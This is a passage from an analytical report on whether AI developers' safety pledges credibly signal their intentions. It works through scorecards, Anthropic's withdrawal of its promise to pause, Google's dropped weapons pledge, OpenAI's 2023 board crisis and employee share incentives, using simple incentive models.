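| Meta | 67% | 21% | C− |
| xAI | Did not sign | 16% | D |

The companies rank similarly in each column, but their scores depend on what the researchers asked. Google scored 77% when any adequate published evidence counted, and 20% when Stelling and colleagues compared its written commitments with those of high-risk industries.

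The Future of Life Institute also found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped pledges to pause if their models became too dangerous. Anthropic still got the highest grade for its framework, even though one reviewer thought its retreat from pledging to pause unilaterally had "undermined safety frameworks across the board". The companies changed these pledges before the conditions for a pause had clearly arisen, much as many firms dropped their emissions targets before 2020.

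### What a high score measures

A point on one of these scales is evidence of a company's type only if an opportunistic firm would have been less likely than a committed one to earn it, and many of the points don't meet that condition. All 16 White House signatories earned a point for reporting what their models could do, which companies also do to market their models. They all earned another for joining an information-sharing forum, because they belonged to the same government-run consortium. Seven of the 30 points each went to at least 14 of the companies, so a company could earn almost a quarter of the points by doing what nearly all the others did.

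The scores also reward disclosure. A company that does 90% of what it promised but publishes evidence for only half of that would score 45%, while one that does 50% and publishes evidence for all of it would score 50%. The Future of Life Institute acknowledges that it can't easily tell poor transparency from poor practice, and that it has to assume companies' official reports are truthful. Half of the ten indicators in its information-sharing category are about signing or endorsing public statements, filing voluntary reports or answering the institute's own survey. Even in its safety-framework category, some companies without a framework got a little credit for having signed commitments.

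A company's size may also matter. In Wang and colleagues' study, the six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association of leading developers, averaged 74%, while the other ten companies averaged 41%. The members may care more about safety, but they are also among the largest developers, with more staff to write reports, and the Forum publishes guidance that helps companies meet such commitments.

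The most informative points are probably those that few companies earned and that an opportunistic firm would find awkward. For example, OpenAI and Anthropic had signed agreements that let a government institute test their models directly, although this access doesn't stop the companies from releasing the models.

### Companies that pledge and companies that don't

These scores don't show what the companies would have done without their pledges. The first group to sign the White House commitments scored 69% on average, and the second group scored 45%. Wang and colleagues suspect that the first group's business practices already fit the commitments better.

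Climate research has found the same kind of selection. *The Impact of Carbon Targets on Firms' Carbon Performance* (2025) reports that companies with better carbon performance were more likely to adopt science-based targets (emissions targets in line with international climate goals). The companies in Jiang and colleagues' sample already had better environmental performance and a higher market value than others that reported to CDP.

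To see how misleading this can be, suppose that 500 of 1,000 companies are already on course to cut their emissions by a quarter. Four hundred of them pledge to make the cut, as do 100 of the other 500, but the pledge changes nobody's behaviour.

| | Companies | Make the cut | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pledged | 500 | 400 | 80% |
| Did not pledge | 500 | 100 | 20% |

The pledge has no effect on the success rate, although it appears to raise the rate by 60 percentage points. A pledge can still be a useful signal to outsiders without being a binding commitment, since a company that pledged is four times as likely to make the cut.

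Pledges can also help companies that were already doing well improve further. *The Impact of Carbon Targets on Firms' Carbon Performance* found that science-based targets led to further emissions cuts even among the best performers, though the cuts took years to appear. A company that expected quick results might therefore give up too early, and a study of only the first year would miss the benefit.

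A pledge can become a weaker signal as more companies make one. Jiang and colleagues found that companies that set emissions targets later tended to have worse environmental performance. They suggest that these companies may have noticed that nobody was holding the earlier ones to account, and announced targets they did not intend to meet. Suppose 500 of 1,000 companies are on course to meet a target, and 400 of those pledge to meet it. If 100 of the companies that are not on course also pledge, the success rate among those that pledged is 80%. If 400 of them pledge, it falls to 50%, the same as for all 1,000 companies.

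## Case record: Anthropic's promise to pause, 2023 to 2026

In September 2023 Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy, the first safety framework from an AI developer and the template for many later ones. Its central promise was to pause if the company's safeguards fell behind its models' abilities. Anthropic withdrew that promise in February 2026. Unusually for a corporate pledge, all nine versions are public, so anyone can check which words changed and when.

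### The promise and its exceptions

The early versions of Anthropic's policy set thresholds for dangerous abilities, such as helping someone make a biological weapon, and specified the safeguards a model would need once it reached them. Anthropic called these sets of safeguards AI Safety Levels, or ASLs. If the safeguards for the next level weren't ready in time, the company would stop development and deployment until they were. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a commentary by Williams and Freund for the research organisation GovAI, quotes Anthropic's description of the policy as "a public commitment not to train or deploy" potentially catastrophic models without adequate protection.

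The promise always had an escape clause. The 2023 version let Anthropic loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", such as when a malicious developer's recklessness was about to cause a global catastrophe that AI could help to prevent. The October 2024 version required much less, saying that Anthropic might lower its safeguards if another developer "will pass, or be on track to imminently pass" one of its thresholds without equivalent protection. Anthropic would then also press the US government to regulate the risk.

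The 2023 clause would apply to a rogue developer about to cause a disaster. The 2024 clause would also apply to an ordinary competitor with an equally capable model and weaker safeguards, and a close race may often include one. So for its last 16 months, the promise to pause depended on how other companies behaved. The clause was in a footnote, so a reader could easily miss this.

Anthropic also eased some smaller requirements. In March 2025 it dropped a commitment to define the tests for each safety level by the time it developed models at the level below. In May 2025 it narrowed its ASL-3 security standard, which no longer required protection against sophisticated insiders stealing a model. The company argued that the main danger at that level came from large numbers of people using an unguarded model, and that theft by a few employees would add little to that danger. That may be correct,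 but the company was judging a change to its own obligations. Some revisions made the policy stricter, such as a new threshold in 2024 for models that can greatly speed up AI research.

### What Anthropic promised instead

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) separated what the company would do regardless of its competitors from its recommendations for the whole industry, which it said it "cannot commit to following" alone. One safeguard that became a recommendation was RAND Security Level 4, meaning security strong enough to stop governments from stealing a model. Anthropic still promised to maintain its existing ASL-3 protections, which include filters against dangerous requests, controls on access and measures against theft.

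It also made two conditional promises to delay, but only for "highly capable" models, roughly those that could double the pace of AI progress. The table compares what the company had promised to do if it reached a relevant threshold without adequate safeguards.

| Situation | September 2023 | October 2024 | February 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic is clearly ahead | Pause | Pause | Delay until it can show that the risk is contained or it loses its lead |
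| All close rivals have strong safeguards | Pause | Pause | Delay until its safeguards match theirs |
| A close rival has weak safeguards | Pause, except in an extreme emergency | May lower its own safeguards | No promise to delay |
| Anthropic can't tell how careful its rivals are | Pause | Pause | No promise to delay |

The last row shows a change in the evidence required. Under the 2024 clause, Anthropic needed a reason to think that a rival was careless before it could relax. Under version 3.0, it has to delay only if it has clear evidence that it is ahead or strong evidence that every relevant rival is careful. If there are four rivals and each has an independent 80% chance of having strong safeguards, the chance that all four do is only 41%, and Anthropic would still need strong evidence that they do.

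Anthropic added a promise to make a "significant effort" to match any rival's better safeguard that it could adopt at similar or lower cost, though it would not necessarily delay a model to do so. It also promised to publish a Risk Report every three to six months, explaining how dangerous it thinks its models are and why it is going ahead with them. The reports cover some models that the company uses only internally. If Anthropic justifies a decision largely by arguing that competitors pose similar risks anyway, its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, must approve the report. The company also publishes a safety roadmap, whose contents it describes as public goals and not "hard commitments".

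Anthropic has revised the policy four times since. In *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.1* (April 2026), Anthropic said it would "strongly consider pausing" even where the policy doesn't require it. This did not restore the old promise, because a company can consider pausing and then carry on. Version 3.2 let the Trust request outside reviews of Risk Reports and approve the reviewers.

The July 2026 version, 3.4, changed who sees the unredacted reports. Anthropic had promised to show them to all staff with regular security clearance, and had pointed out that these employees could object if the public version hid too much. Now it must show them to at least 200 employees, and the rest see a version with minimal redactions. The company cited its growth and the sensitivity of some information. It also promised to disclose in general terms when it redacts the public version.

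Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* also redefined the threshold that triggers the remaining promises to delay, so that they apply in fewer situations. Suppose AI tools make progress twice as fast as it would otherwise have been, but other obstacles keep it no faster than last year. This could have crossed the threshold under version 3.1 but doesn't under version 3.4. Anthropic explained that it wanted to detect the start of runaway self-improvement and that a steady trend might simply continue. It still listed version 3.4 as current on 2 December 2026.

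### What a breach would have cost

Quek's four kinds of cost help to show how much of what Anthropic spent on safety could have affected a later decision to pause.

| What Anthropic paid or risked | Kind of cost | Effect on a later decision to pause |
|---|---|---|
| Building the ASL-3 safeguards | Mostly sunk | None, since the money is gone either way |
| Running the safeguards, writing Risk Reports, paying for a yearly outside review | Instalment | Little, since the company pays whether or not it pauses and could amend the policy to stop |
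| A reputation for keeping its word | Tied hands | Favours pausing, by an unknown amount |
| A deposit to recover by keeping the promise | Reducible | None, since the policy includes no deposit |

According to Williams and Freund, Holden Karnofsky, who led the work on version 3.0, stressed how much effort the ASL-3 safeguards had taken. That effort is some evidence that the company was willing to work to keep its promises, though any developer wants to protect its models from theft. But the safeguards did nothing to make the next level easier to reach than to abandon. Karnofsky thought that the highest security level on RAND's scale is not currently possible.

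Reputation was therefore the only thing in the table that could have made Anthropic pause against its immediate interest. Customers might have left after a breach, employees might have resigned, and governments might have stepped in. None of them had a claim to a fixed sum, and the policy gave nobody outside the company the power to enforce the promise. (California and New York have since made developers publish safety frameworks.)

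In October 2024 Anthropic disclosed four ways in which it had fallen short of the first version of its policy. For example, it had finished one round of tests three days late, and some tests had not used basic techniques for drawing out a model's full abilities. It judged the risk minimal in every case. Its response to three of the four included changing the policy, and it extended the interval between tests from three months to six. The disclosure counts in Anthropic's favour, because an opportunistic firm would probably have kept quiet about such small lapses, but the company itself decided how to respond to them.

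Anthropic could also withdraw the promise before breaking it. Under the policy, the chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy propose changes, and the board approves them after consulting the Trust. The company has to publish a new version by the day it takes effect, so the public may get no warning.

This limits the deterrent effect of reputation. Suppose a developer would lose 300 in reputation by openly breaking its promise, but only 80 by first withdrawing it with an explanation. If releasing the model is worth 150, the developer withdraws the promise and gains 70. So *F* in the earlier condition for keeping a promise is the smaller of the two losses. Much the same happened with the corporate emissions targets that disappeared before their deadlines.

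### Why Anthropic says it withdrew the promise

The company's main argument, made in version 3.0, is that if one developer paused while others carried on, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace" and the careful developer would lose its ability to do useful safety research. According to Semafor, an Anthropic executive told *TIME* that it made no sense to "make unilateral commitments" if competitors were "blazing ahead".

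In Gan's model of an AI race, one laboratory can't slow the race by slowing down alone, which supports part of this argument. But Williams and Freund think a lone pause would have been a credible signal that Anthropic considered the danger serious, and might have prompted governments or other companies to act. They doubt that a Risk Report would get the same reaction, even if Anthropic concluded in it that the risk was unacceptable and then defended going ahead.

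The argument also doesn't explain the timing, because Anthropic had competitors in 2023 too. The company seems to have come to think it less likely that others would join in. Karnofsky wrote that "sufficient regulation isn't looking likely". Anthropic withdrew the promise in anticipation of a problem, and acknowledged that no developer had yet had to pause while careless rivals moved ahead.

Anthropic's other argument is that strict thresholds rewarded the company for not admitting that it had reached them. Suppose a developer's model gives unclear test results. If the developer declares that the model has crossed a threshold, it has to hold the model back and forgo 150. If it declares that the model has not, it loses 300 in reputation, but only if outsiders later show that it was wrong. If the chance of that is below 50%, the developer does better by declaring that the model has not crossed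 the threshold.

There is some evidence that this problem was real. On 10 February 2026, Anthropic concluded that its new model, Claude Opus 4.6, had not crossed a threshold for automating AI research, but said that ruling this out was becoming harder and required more subjective judgement than it would like. The blogger Mowshowitz, in *Claude Opus 4.6*, agreed with the decision to release the model but thought Anthropic's process for judging such risks was "breaking down". Two weeks after announcing its conclusion, Anthropic withdrew the promise to pause.

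However, when a judge is unreliable, finding a better one is an alternative to dropping the penalty. Anthropic replied that no well-established organisations existed to review its reports, and it promised a full outside review only for highly capable models whose reports it had heavily redacted. Williams and Freund object that the company could have helped such organisations develop by committing to use them.

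The research organisation METR provided some outside checking by reviewing part of the first Risk Report. Its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* notes that Anthropic answered more than two dozen of METR's questions, and that the report relied substantially on evidence the public could not see. Under the new system, Anthropic still decides whether a model is highly capable, so the incentive it complained about remains wherever the promises to delay apply.

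### Broken promise or honest correction

Critics attributed the withdrawal to bad faith. On 18 November 2026, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, the non-profit Center for AI Safety published *The MisAnthropic Statement*. It accuses the company of using "safety branding" to court investors, employees and the public while it "quietly weakened its safety pledges", and concludes that Anthropic "is not a safe AI company". *‘Not a safe AI company’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the Center specifically cited the decision to drop the unilateral commitments to pause.

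Anthropic announced the February change, explained it and recorded it in a changelog, so "quietly" doesn't describe it well. The word fits the 2024 change to the escape clause better. According to Williams and Freund, many people had understood the promise to be binding, and Anthropic failed to correct them. If so, the company was trusted as though its commitment were firm, while the conditions left it free not to pause.

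The signatories include several well-known safety researchers and the economist Oliver Hart, who won a Nobel prize for his work on contracts. Another is Guillaume Verdon, who founded a movement that wants to build AI as fast as possible and presumably signed for reasons other than the loss of a pause. The statement also covers Anthropic's lobbying and its pursuit of AI that improves itself. So the number of signatures, which had passed 1,000 within a week, doesn't show how many people thought the company had broken a promise.

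Williams and Freund began with a rather negative view of the change and became more positive. If Anthropic had reached a threshold unprepared, they reasoned, it could have paused and fallen behind, or used the escape clause, which would have given it a reason to play down the extra risk from its own models. The alternative was to admit in advance that it might not pause, explain why, and publish more about the risks. They preferred this because they thought honesty about constraints was better than a commitment the company wouldn't follow.

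This argument depends on how likely Anthropic was to keep its word. Williams and Freund already thought a pause unlikely, so in their view the public lost little. Someone who thought there was a 40% chance of a pause would see a much larger loss. The comparison also leaves out the option of making the promise harder to break. Williams and Freund suggest modest steps in that direction, such as a minimum budget for the roadmap's goals or a rule that the board must approve the release of very capable models. But even a careful company has no reason to commit to pausing alone if it believes that would do harm, so the disagreement is about strategy as well as honesty.

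Anthropic has kept at least some of its replacement promises. By April it had met two of its roadmap goals, including one to start ambitious research projects on security. The August 2026 Risk Report covered an unreleased model. Mowshowitz notes in *Anthropic Risk Report* that this model scored 62.8% on a test of how well it could stand in for the company's researchers, compared with 50.3% for an earlier model, Mythos 5. Outsiders would not have learned that such a model existed from a promise to pause alone. But publishing a report is a much smaller sacrifice than stopping work, so the reports are weak evidence of whether Anthropic would stop.

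### The price of a damaged reputation

Anthropic's stock market debut roughly indicates what its reputation for restraint was worth to investors. *Anthropic Accused of Recklessness as it Goes Public* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that the company raised more than $81 billion at an initial valuation of $1.5 trillion, the largest share offering on record. The offering came nine months after Anthropic dropped the promise and one day after the critics' statement.

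Investors did not abandon the company, but nobody knows what they would have paid if it had kept its promise. A loss of 1% of the valuation would be $15 billion, more than any bond an AI developer is likely to post, yet nobody could detect it in the price of a company whose shares had never traded before. Investors might just as easily have paid less for a company that had promised to stop work at an unpredictable moment.

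Other people did penalize Anthropic. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, reports that several prominent safety researchers had broken with the company in the preceding months and that more than 100 protesters gathered outside its headquarters on the day of the share offering. A former employee who had resigned over safety spoke to the protesters. Their main complaint was about self-improving AI, so it is hard to say how much of this opposition Anthropic would have avoided by keeping its promise to pause.

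### A delay without a promise

On 30 November 2026, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks to protect its models better against theft and improve their alignment (how reliably they act as people intend). He said that no incident had prompted the decision and that the delay could last longer if progress by January was unsatisfactory. Eadicicco (2026) reports in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that the company also paused the general release of new advanced models.

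Nolan reports that Anthropic had already moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security work and was moving more than 100 others. The company also said it would wait 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier before using it to research more capable models. Amodei called for a legal waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days.

*Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) quotes the CEO's view that six weeks is "very substantial" in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. If Anthropic had a three-month lead, a six-week delay would use up nearly half of it. That is a real sacrifice, and the policy's published commitments to delay don't obviously account for it. As a signal, the six-week delay resembles the delayed release of Claude in 2022.

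It has similar weaknesses. Outsiders can't see when training would otherwise have started, or whether the company needed the time anyway. The announcement came twelve days after a public attack on the company's safety record. Nolan reports that the shares rose about 7% when the market opened, a gain of about $105 billion at the initial valuation. If investors welcomed the delay, an opportunistic company might have announced it too. But rumours also spread that weekend that Anthropic had made a breakthrough in defeating encryption, so the rise may have had nothing to do with safety.

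In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), Anthropic's chief executive calls pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". He adds that Anthropic would stop if it concluded that nobody could build AI safely. Because the condition is the company's own belief, outsiders could never show that it had broken this promise.

Amodei also wants a law to stop any developer from training or releasing models above certain thresholds without matching improvements in safety, according to *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (Ortutay, 2026). This would apply something close to Anthropic's 2023 promise to every developer, as one would expect from a company that gave up the promise because its rivals had not made it. But a company might also say this to get credit for supporting a law it didn't expect to pass. The details of Anthropic's lobbying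 are better evidence, and they are mixed. An earlier draft bill from Anthropic leaked that autumn, and Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, judged it not clearly better than no bill because it would have overridden so much state law. By the end of November, Amodei was arguing that states should be free to go further than federal law in most areas.

### Changed aims, stronger temptation or a promise that never bound

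Anthropic may have come to care less about safety for its own sake. The departures and the approaching share offering are consistent with this. But Amodei was chief executive throughout, and the company did not lower its existing safeguards when it dropped the promise. Its later delay also fits poorly with a simple loss of interest in safety. Its aims could still have changed gradually, since the same leaders can come to want different things as a company grows from about 50 people to one of the most valuable in the world.

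The temptation to break the promise almost certainly grew. Anthropic had far more revenue and investment at stake in 2026 than in 2023, and its models were approaching thresholds that required safeguards it did not have. It kept the protections it had already put in place and dropped those it had not. A firm with unchanged values might do this when its promise becomes harder to keep, but an opportunistic firm would do the same.

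Anthropic gives a slightly different explanation, that a lone pause would do little for safety. This lowers *v*, the value of keeping the promise, without changing the company's aims. In the condition *F* ≥ *T* − *v*, a lower *v* has the same effect as a higher temptation *T*. Outsiders who see only the decision can't tell whether the company stopped caring or stopped believing its promise would help.

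The texts best support the view that the promise never bound the company very tightly. Anthropic could amend it, nobody could collect a penalty, and from October 2024 one careless rival could have released the company from it. Even so, Anthropic counts the pressure its policy put on staff to finish safeguards among its successes, and the ASL-3 protections are real. The promise may have been strong enough to make the company build safeguards it could afford, but not to make it give up a model.

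How much the episode should change an observer's opinion of Anthropic depends on how likely a careful firm would have been to drop the promise. Suppose the observer initially puts the chance that Anthropic is careful at 50%, and thinks 90% of opportunistic firms would have dropped the promise under these conditions. If 60% of careful firms would have done so too, the chance that Anthropic is careful falls to 40%. If no careful firm would have, it falls to zero, and if 90% would have, it stays at 50%. Much of the argument between Anthropic's critics and its defenders is about the share of careful firms that would have dropped the promise, which can't be estimated from a single case.

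The case shows that a company can publish a detailed safety pledge, spend heavily on the early stages and drop the most expensive part after 29 months without owing anyone a payment. It doesn't show whether Anthropic would have paused, because the company withdrew the promise before it had to choose. The delays that Anthropic still promises may be a better test. If all its close rivals adopt strong safeguards, or if it gains a clear lead with a highly capable model, it can no longer cite competition as its reason for going ahead.

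## Case records: whose intentions a company's pledge reveals

So far, this report has treated a firm as one person who is either careful or opportunistic. But in practice a company's pledge may come from its engineers, its directors or its founders, who can disagree about whether to keep it. When a company sacrifices a lot for safety, outsiders may be learning about the intentions of people who won't be the ones deciding later whether to keep the pledge.

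### What can outlast the people in a firm

Kreps (1990), in *Corporate Culture and Economic Theory*, explained how customers could trust a firm even if nobody stayed with it for long. As in Tadelis's later models, the firm is a name that each owner buys, uses for a short time and then sells. Customers trust the name only if no owner has ever abused their trust.

Apply this to the developer whose model fails a safety test, again in millions of dollars. Each owner pays *p* for the name. An owner who keeps the promise earns 100 and can sell the name for *p*. An owner who breaks it earns 250 and has nothing to sell. Owners therefore keep the promise if

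−*p* + 100 + *p* ≥ −*p* + 250, which means *p* ≥ 150.

Even an entirely opportunistic owner would keep the promise on these terms, because breaking it would damage the firm's reputation. Itoh (2016) writes in *A Retrospective* that the firm bears the reputation and each successive employer has a vested interest in preserving it. What passes from one owner to the next is therefore an asset rather than an intention, and it stops securing the promise once an owner would gain more by breaking it than the reputation is worth.

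Kreps also thought that a firm needs simple principles because no contract can cover every event, and partly so that subordinates can check whether their superiors are acting fairly. An engineer can apply "We don't build weapons" to a new contract much more easily than "We develop AI responsibly."

In *Group agency* (2011), the philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit argue that some groups are agents over and above their members. Their argument draws on a puzzle about voting. Suppose three directors must decide whether to hold back a model, and each thinks the company should do so only if the model failed its test and the promise still applies.

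| Director | Did the model fail? | Does the promise still apply? | Hold the model back? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| B | Yes | No | No |
| C | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

If the board votes on the first two questions and accepts the conclusion that follows from its answers, it holds the model back, even though two of the three directors would release it. A procedure like this could keep a company careful for a while after most of its leaders had stopped wanting it to be.

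The philosopher Lars Moen doubts that treating groups as agents helps to predict their behaviour, because he thinks List and Pettit underrate strategic interaction between members. Director B, for example, could get the release he wants by claiming that the model passed. The majority would then find that it passed, and the procedure would no longer protect the promise. The directors might also change the procedure. To predict what a company will do, an observer still has to know who has power in it and what they want.

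### Google's engineers and the weapons promise

In 2018 Google employees protested against the company's work on Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI in drone surveillance. Google did not renew the contract, and it wrote its AI principles in response to the outcry, according to EPIC's *Google Rolls Back Responsible AI Principles* (2025). The principles included weapons in a list headed "AI applications we will not pursue". *Google nixes language on weapons in AI principles* (Love, Solon and Alba, 2025) reported that the list had disappeared.

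Google removed the pledge on 4 February 2025, after nearly seven years. The old principles had ruled out technologies whose purpose violated widely accepted principles of human rights. NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Google Joins Other Tech Giants In Retreating From Human Rights Commitments* (2025) calls the replacement "almost meaningless", since it promises only due diligence to align the work with such principles, along with "user goals" and "social responsibility". An engineer could have cited the old wording to object to a weapons contract, but could cite the new wording only to object to the quality of the company's review.

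The Star's *Google pledge against using AI for weapons vanishes* (2025) notes that Sundar Pichai first outlined the promises. He was still in charge when Google dropped them, so a new chief executive can't explain the change. Pichai may have changed his mind, or he may never have cared much about the promise.

The market and the politics had changed more clearly. The pledge had set Google apart from Amazon and Microsoft, which could still take the work it refused. AI could also do far more by 2025, so military contracts were probably worth more. Google removed the list a few weeks after Pichai attended Donald Trump's inauguration. The company referred reporters to a blog post in which two senior executives argued that "democracies should lead in AI development". Bicheno (2025), in *If you don’t like Google’s AI principles… well, it has others*, points out that the post did not highlight the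 removal.

Staff influence is harder to measure, but it had probably fallen. Google gave up a contract after the earlier staff petition, but in April 2024 it fired 28 employees after sit-ins against its cloud contract with the Israeli government. The two protests aren't fully comparable, because occupying an office is more disruptive than signing a petition.

The employees who protested in 2018 risked their standing at work, and the company's shareholders gave up the revenue, but neither group could stop Pichai and his colleagues from deleting the promise at any time. The promise was therefore good evidence of what many engineers wanted and of how much the managers needed them that year, but poor evidence of what the managers wanted. The students in Nakayachi and Watabe's study gave a company little credit for inspections it accepted under pressure for the same reason.

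The engineers' anger was part of the forfeit *F* in the earlier condition for keeping a promise, *F* ≥ *T* − *v*. If a weapons contract was worth 150 and a revolt would have cost Google 300 in lost staff, even managers with no objection to weapons would have refused the contract. If such contracts later became worth 400 and a revolt would cost only 100, the same managers would take them.

### OpenAI's board and its staff

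In 2023 a non-profit board controlled OpenAI, and its independent directors held no shares in the business. Outsiders could reasonably take this as a sign that OpenAI would put its mission ahead of profit, since the board could dismiss a chief executive who did not.

Helen Toner, one of the directors, co-authored the CSET brief on costly signals that compared OpenAI unfavourably with Anthropic. Axios (2023) noted press reports that the brief was one source of tension between the board and chief executive Sam Altman. In Toner's account, reported by Fortune (2024), years of distrust came to a head after the brief appeared. She has said that Altman then lied to other directors to get her off the board, and that the board had learned about ChatGPT's release from Twitter. She said the four directors who fired him had concluded that they "just couldn't believe things that Sam was telling us". OpenAI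 did not respond to Fortune's request for comment.

The board removed Altman on 17 November 2023, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with it. Most employees threatened to leave for Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, which had offered to hire them. Altman returned within five days, and three of the four directors who had fired him lost their seats. One of the three, Toner, claimed that a company lawyer had tried to intimidate her during the crisis (Robison, 2023, *One of the two female OpenAI board members replaced*).

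The directors had the legal power to dismiss Altman but bore little of the financial cost of doing so. Investors stood to lose a lot of money, as did employees, who had expected to sell some of their shares in a deal that the crisis put in doubt. These two groups could make the decision unworkable, because the board would have had little left to govern if nearly all the staff had left. They used that power, and the decision was reversed within a week.

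The letter is weak evidence that OpenAI's staff cared little about safety. Almost everyone signed it, so a signature barely distinguished people who cared about safety from people who didn't. The board had explained itself poorly, and some employees may have signed out of loyalty to Altman or fear of being the only one who didn't. A law firm's 2024 review also attributed the firing to a breakdown of trust, not to concerns about product safety. So the crisis showed that the board could not enforce a decision most of the staff opposed, but not whether they would have opposed holding back a dangerous model.

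Later testimony raised a similar doubt about a safeguard inside OpenAI. Mira Murati, the company's former chief technology officer, testified under oath in a lawsuit brought by Elon Musk, who owned a competitor. *Under Threat of Perjury* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) reports her saying that Altman, the chief executive, had wrongly told her the legal team had cleared a new model to skip the internal safety board. She said she did not believe he was telling the truth. If she is right, the board was evidence of the intentions of the people who ran it, but much weaker evidence of what Altman would do when it constrained him.

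OpenAI restructured in 2025, which changed the legal arrangements, but any board still needs staff who are willing to work under its decisions.

### The Anthropic founders' giving pledge

Anthropic's founders may seem to avoid this problem, because they are promising their own money and expect to keep control of the company. In January 2026 Amodei announced that he and his six co-founders would give away 80% of their wealth. Sataua (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s founders’ 80% giving pledge could be worth nearly $80 billion* that they hold about 1.69 billion shares. At the offering price of $83, those shares were worth about $140 billion, which makes the pledge worth $112 billion.

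Nobody can enforce the founders' pledge. Canelakes (2026), in *'Voluntary, revocable'*, quotes the company's share prospectus, which describes the pledges as "voluntary, revocable expressions" of intent that are not legally binding. The founders haven't settled the timing, amounts or recipients, so no particular charity has been promised money. They also can't sell most of their shares yet. Their lockup could last until November 2027, though they may be able to sell some shares after about six months. So far they have given up almost nothing by making the pledge, though abandoning it would embarrass them.

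Similar promises have a poor record. Fortune (January 2026) reports that critics say most signatories of the Giving Pledge, the campaign started by Bill Gates, Melinda French Gates and Warren Buffett, have not yet followed through. Of the original signatories who have died, only about 36% had given away the half of their wealth they promised.

If the founders do give the money away, that will be strong evidence that they did not build the company mainly to get rich. But a safety pledge requires more than that, because a founder with no interest in wealth might still badly want to build powerful AI first, or believe that everyone is safer if Anthropic does.

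The effect on temptation is also less obvious than it looks. Suppose the founders decide whether to release a failed model, and they count a fraction *s* of the company's gains and losses as their own. If *v* is now the value that the founders themselves put on keeping the company's word, they keep the promise when

*v* ≥ *s*(*T* − *F*).

With a temptation of 150 and no forfeit, the amount they have to care depends on what they count.

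| What the founders count as their own | Fraction of the company | Smallest *v* that keeps the promise |
|---|---|---|
| Everything the company gains | 100% | 150 |
| Their whole stake, including the part for charity | 9.4% | 14 |
| Only the fifth of their stake that they would keep | 1.9% | 3 |

If the founders care little about the size of their donations, the pledge reduces their temptation from 14 to 3. But founders who promise $112 billion to charity presumably want charities to have it, and a higher share price gives those charities more, so these founders would be just as tempted as before. A small personal stake also weakens deterrence, because if the company forfeited 300, the founders would lose less than 6 of their own money. The smaller their stake, the more the company's conduct depends on what they value besides money.

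The founders will have plenty of opportunity to act on those values. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes a single Class F share, which carries 50.1% of the votes on matters put to shareholders generally and no economic rights. The founders hold it through a joint company. A founder could give away 98% of their ordinary shares, stay in that company, and still help decide how the Class F share is voted. The Long-Term Benefit Trust elects most of the board.

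Anthropic's founders can withdraw their own giving pledge, and they will also have great influence over the company's safety decisions. That makes the pledge more relevant to Anthropic's future conduct than the engineers' protest was to Google's. It is still a promise about money, and the founders have yet to pay most of it.

### When staff and leaders disagree

Employees can have different aims from their company, even when it still describes itself as careful. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, drew on more than two dozen people familiar with debates at the two companies. According to them, many employees no longer believe the strongest unreleased models can be released safely. Some want to stop training new models, while others think the problems are fixable. Researchers and other employees said they feared executives would choose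 profits over safety.

An OpenAI spokesperson replied that new safety requirements could slow its releases. Anthropic's spokesperson said the company might hold back "even when it costs us" and had already delayed training a model to improve security. The article can't have caused that earlier delay, although pressure from staff might have.

"Many" doesn't tell us the percentage, and worried employees are probably more likely to talk to a reporter. But employees can see unreleased models and hear arguments that outsiders can't. If the people who know a company's leaders best doubt that those leaders will put safety first, outsiders have a reason to discount the company's statements. The employees could still be wrong about their leaders' motives, and an executive may disagree with them about the risk without being greedy.

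The report also gives reason to doubt that a cautious workforce makes a company cautious. Employees may agree that a model is too dangerous and still be unable to stop its release, unless enough of them are willing to leave and the company would struggle to replace them. OpenAI's staff had this power in 2023 because they acted together and had jobs available elsewhere. Organising a revolt over a disputed test result is harder than organising one over the sudden firing of a well-known boss.

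### Hiring, departures and shares

A workforce can preserve a company's aims longer than a chief executive can, because thousands of people rarely leave at once. Employees who joined because of a safety pledge also have a personal reason to defend it. But growth can dilute their influence even if nobody leaves or changes their mind. If 80% of a firm's first 50 employees put safety first, but only 40% of the next 4,950 do, the overall share falls to just over 40%.

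Departures can speed this up. Suppose a company of 1,000 people, 60% of whom put safety first, drops an important pledge. Each year afterwards, 20% of the safety-first employees and 10% of the others leave, and 40% of the replacements put safety first. The safety-first share falls to 54% after one year and just under 50% after two, and settles at 25%. If the company had kept the pledge and the two departure rates were swapped, the share would have settled at about 57%.

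Resigning over safety is a costly signal, since the employee gives up a salary and often unvested shares. Outsiders may therefore learn a lot about what the employee believes. But the company loses someone who would have objected next time, so a wave of principled resignations can make its later conduct worse. Staying is harder to interpret, because employees may stay to argue for safety or because the pay is good.

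Shares give employees more reason to stay and to want growth. In *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*, Pollard (2026) expects many Anthropic employees to become millionaires, though many can't sell or give away most of their shares until spring 2027. If a pause cut the share price by 10% before then, an employee with $5 million in shares would lose $500,000.

Employees who plan to give their shares away also have a financial reason to dislike a pause. About half of Anthropic's staff take part in a share donation programme, and Canelakes reports that the company gives three shares for each one pledged by longer-serving employees. An employee who pledges $1 million of stock on those terms directs $4 million to charity, so the charity would lose $400,000 if the share price fell by 10%. Anthropic's Public Benefit Fund, which holds about 5% of the company, can also receive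 more shares as the company's value rises. These incentives do not mean that employees will put the share price ahead of safety.

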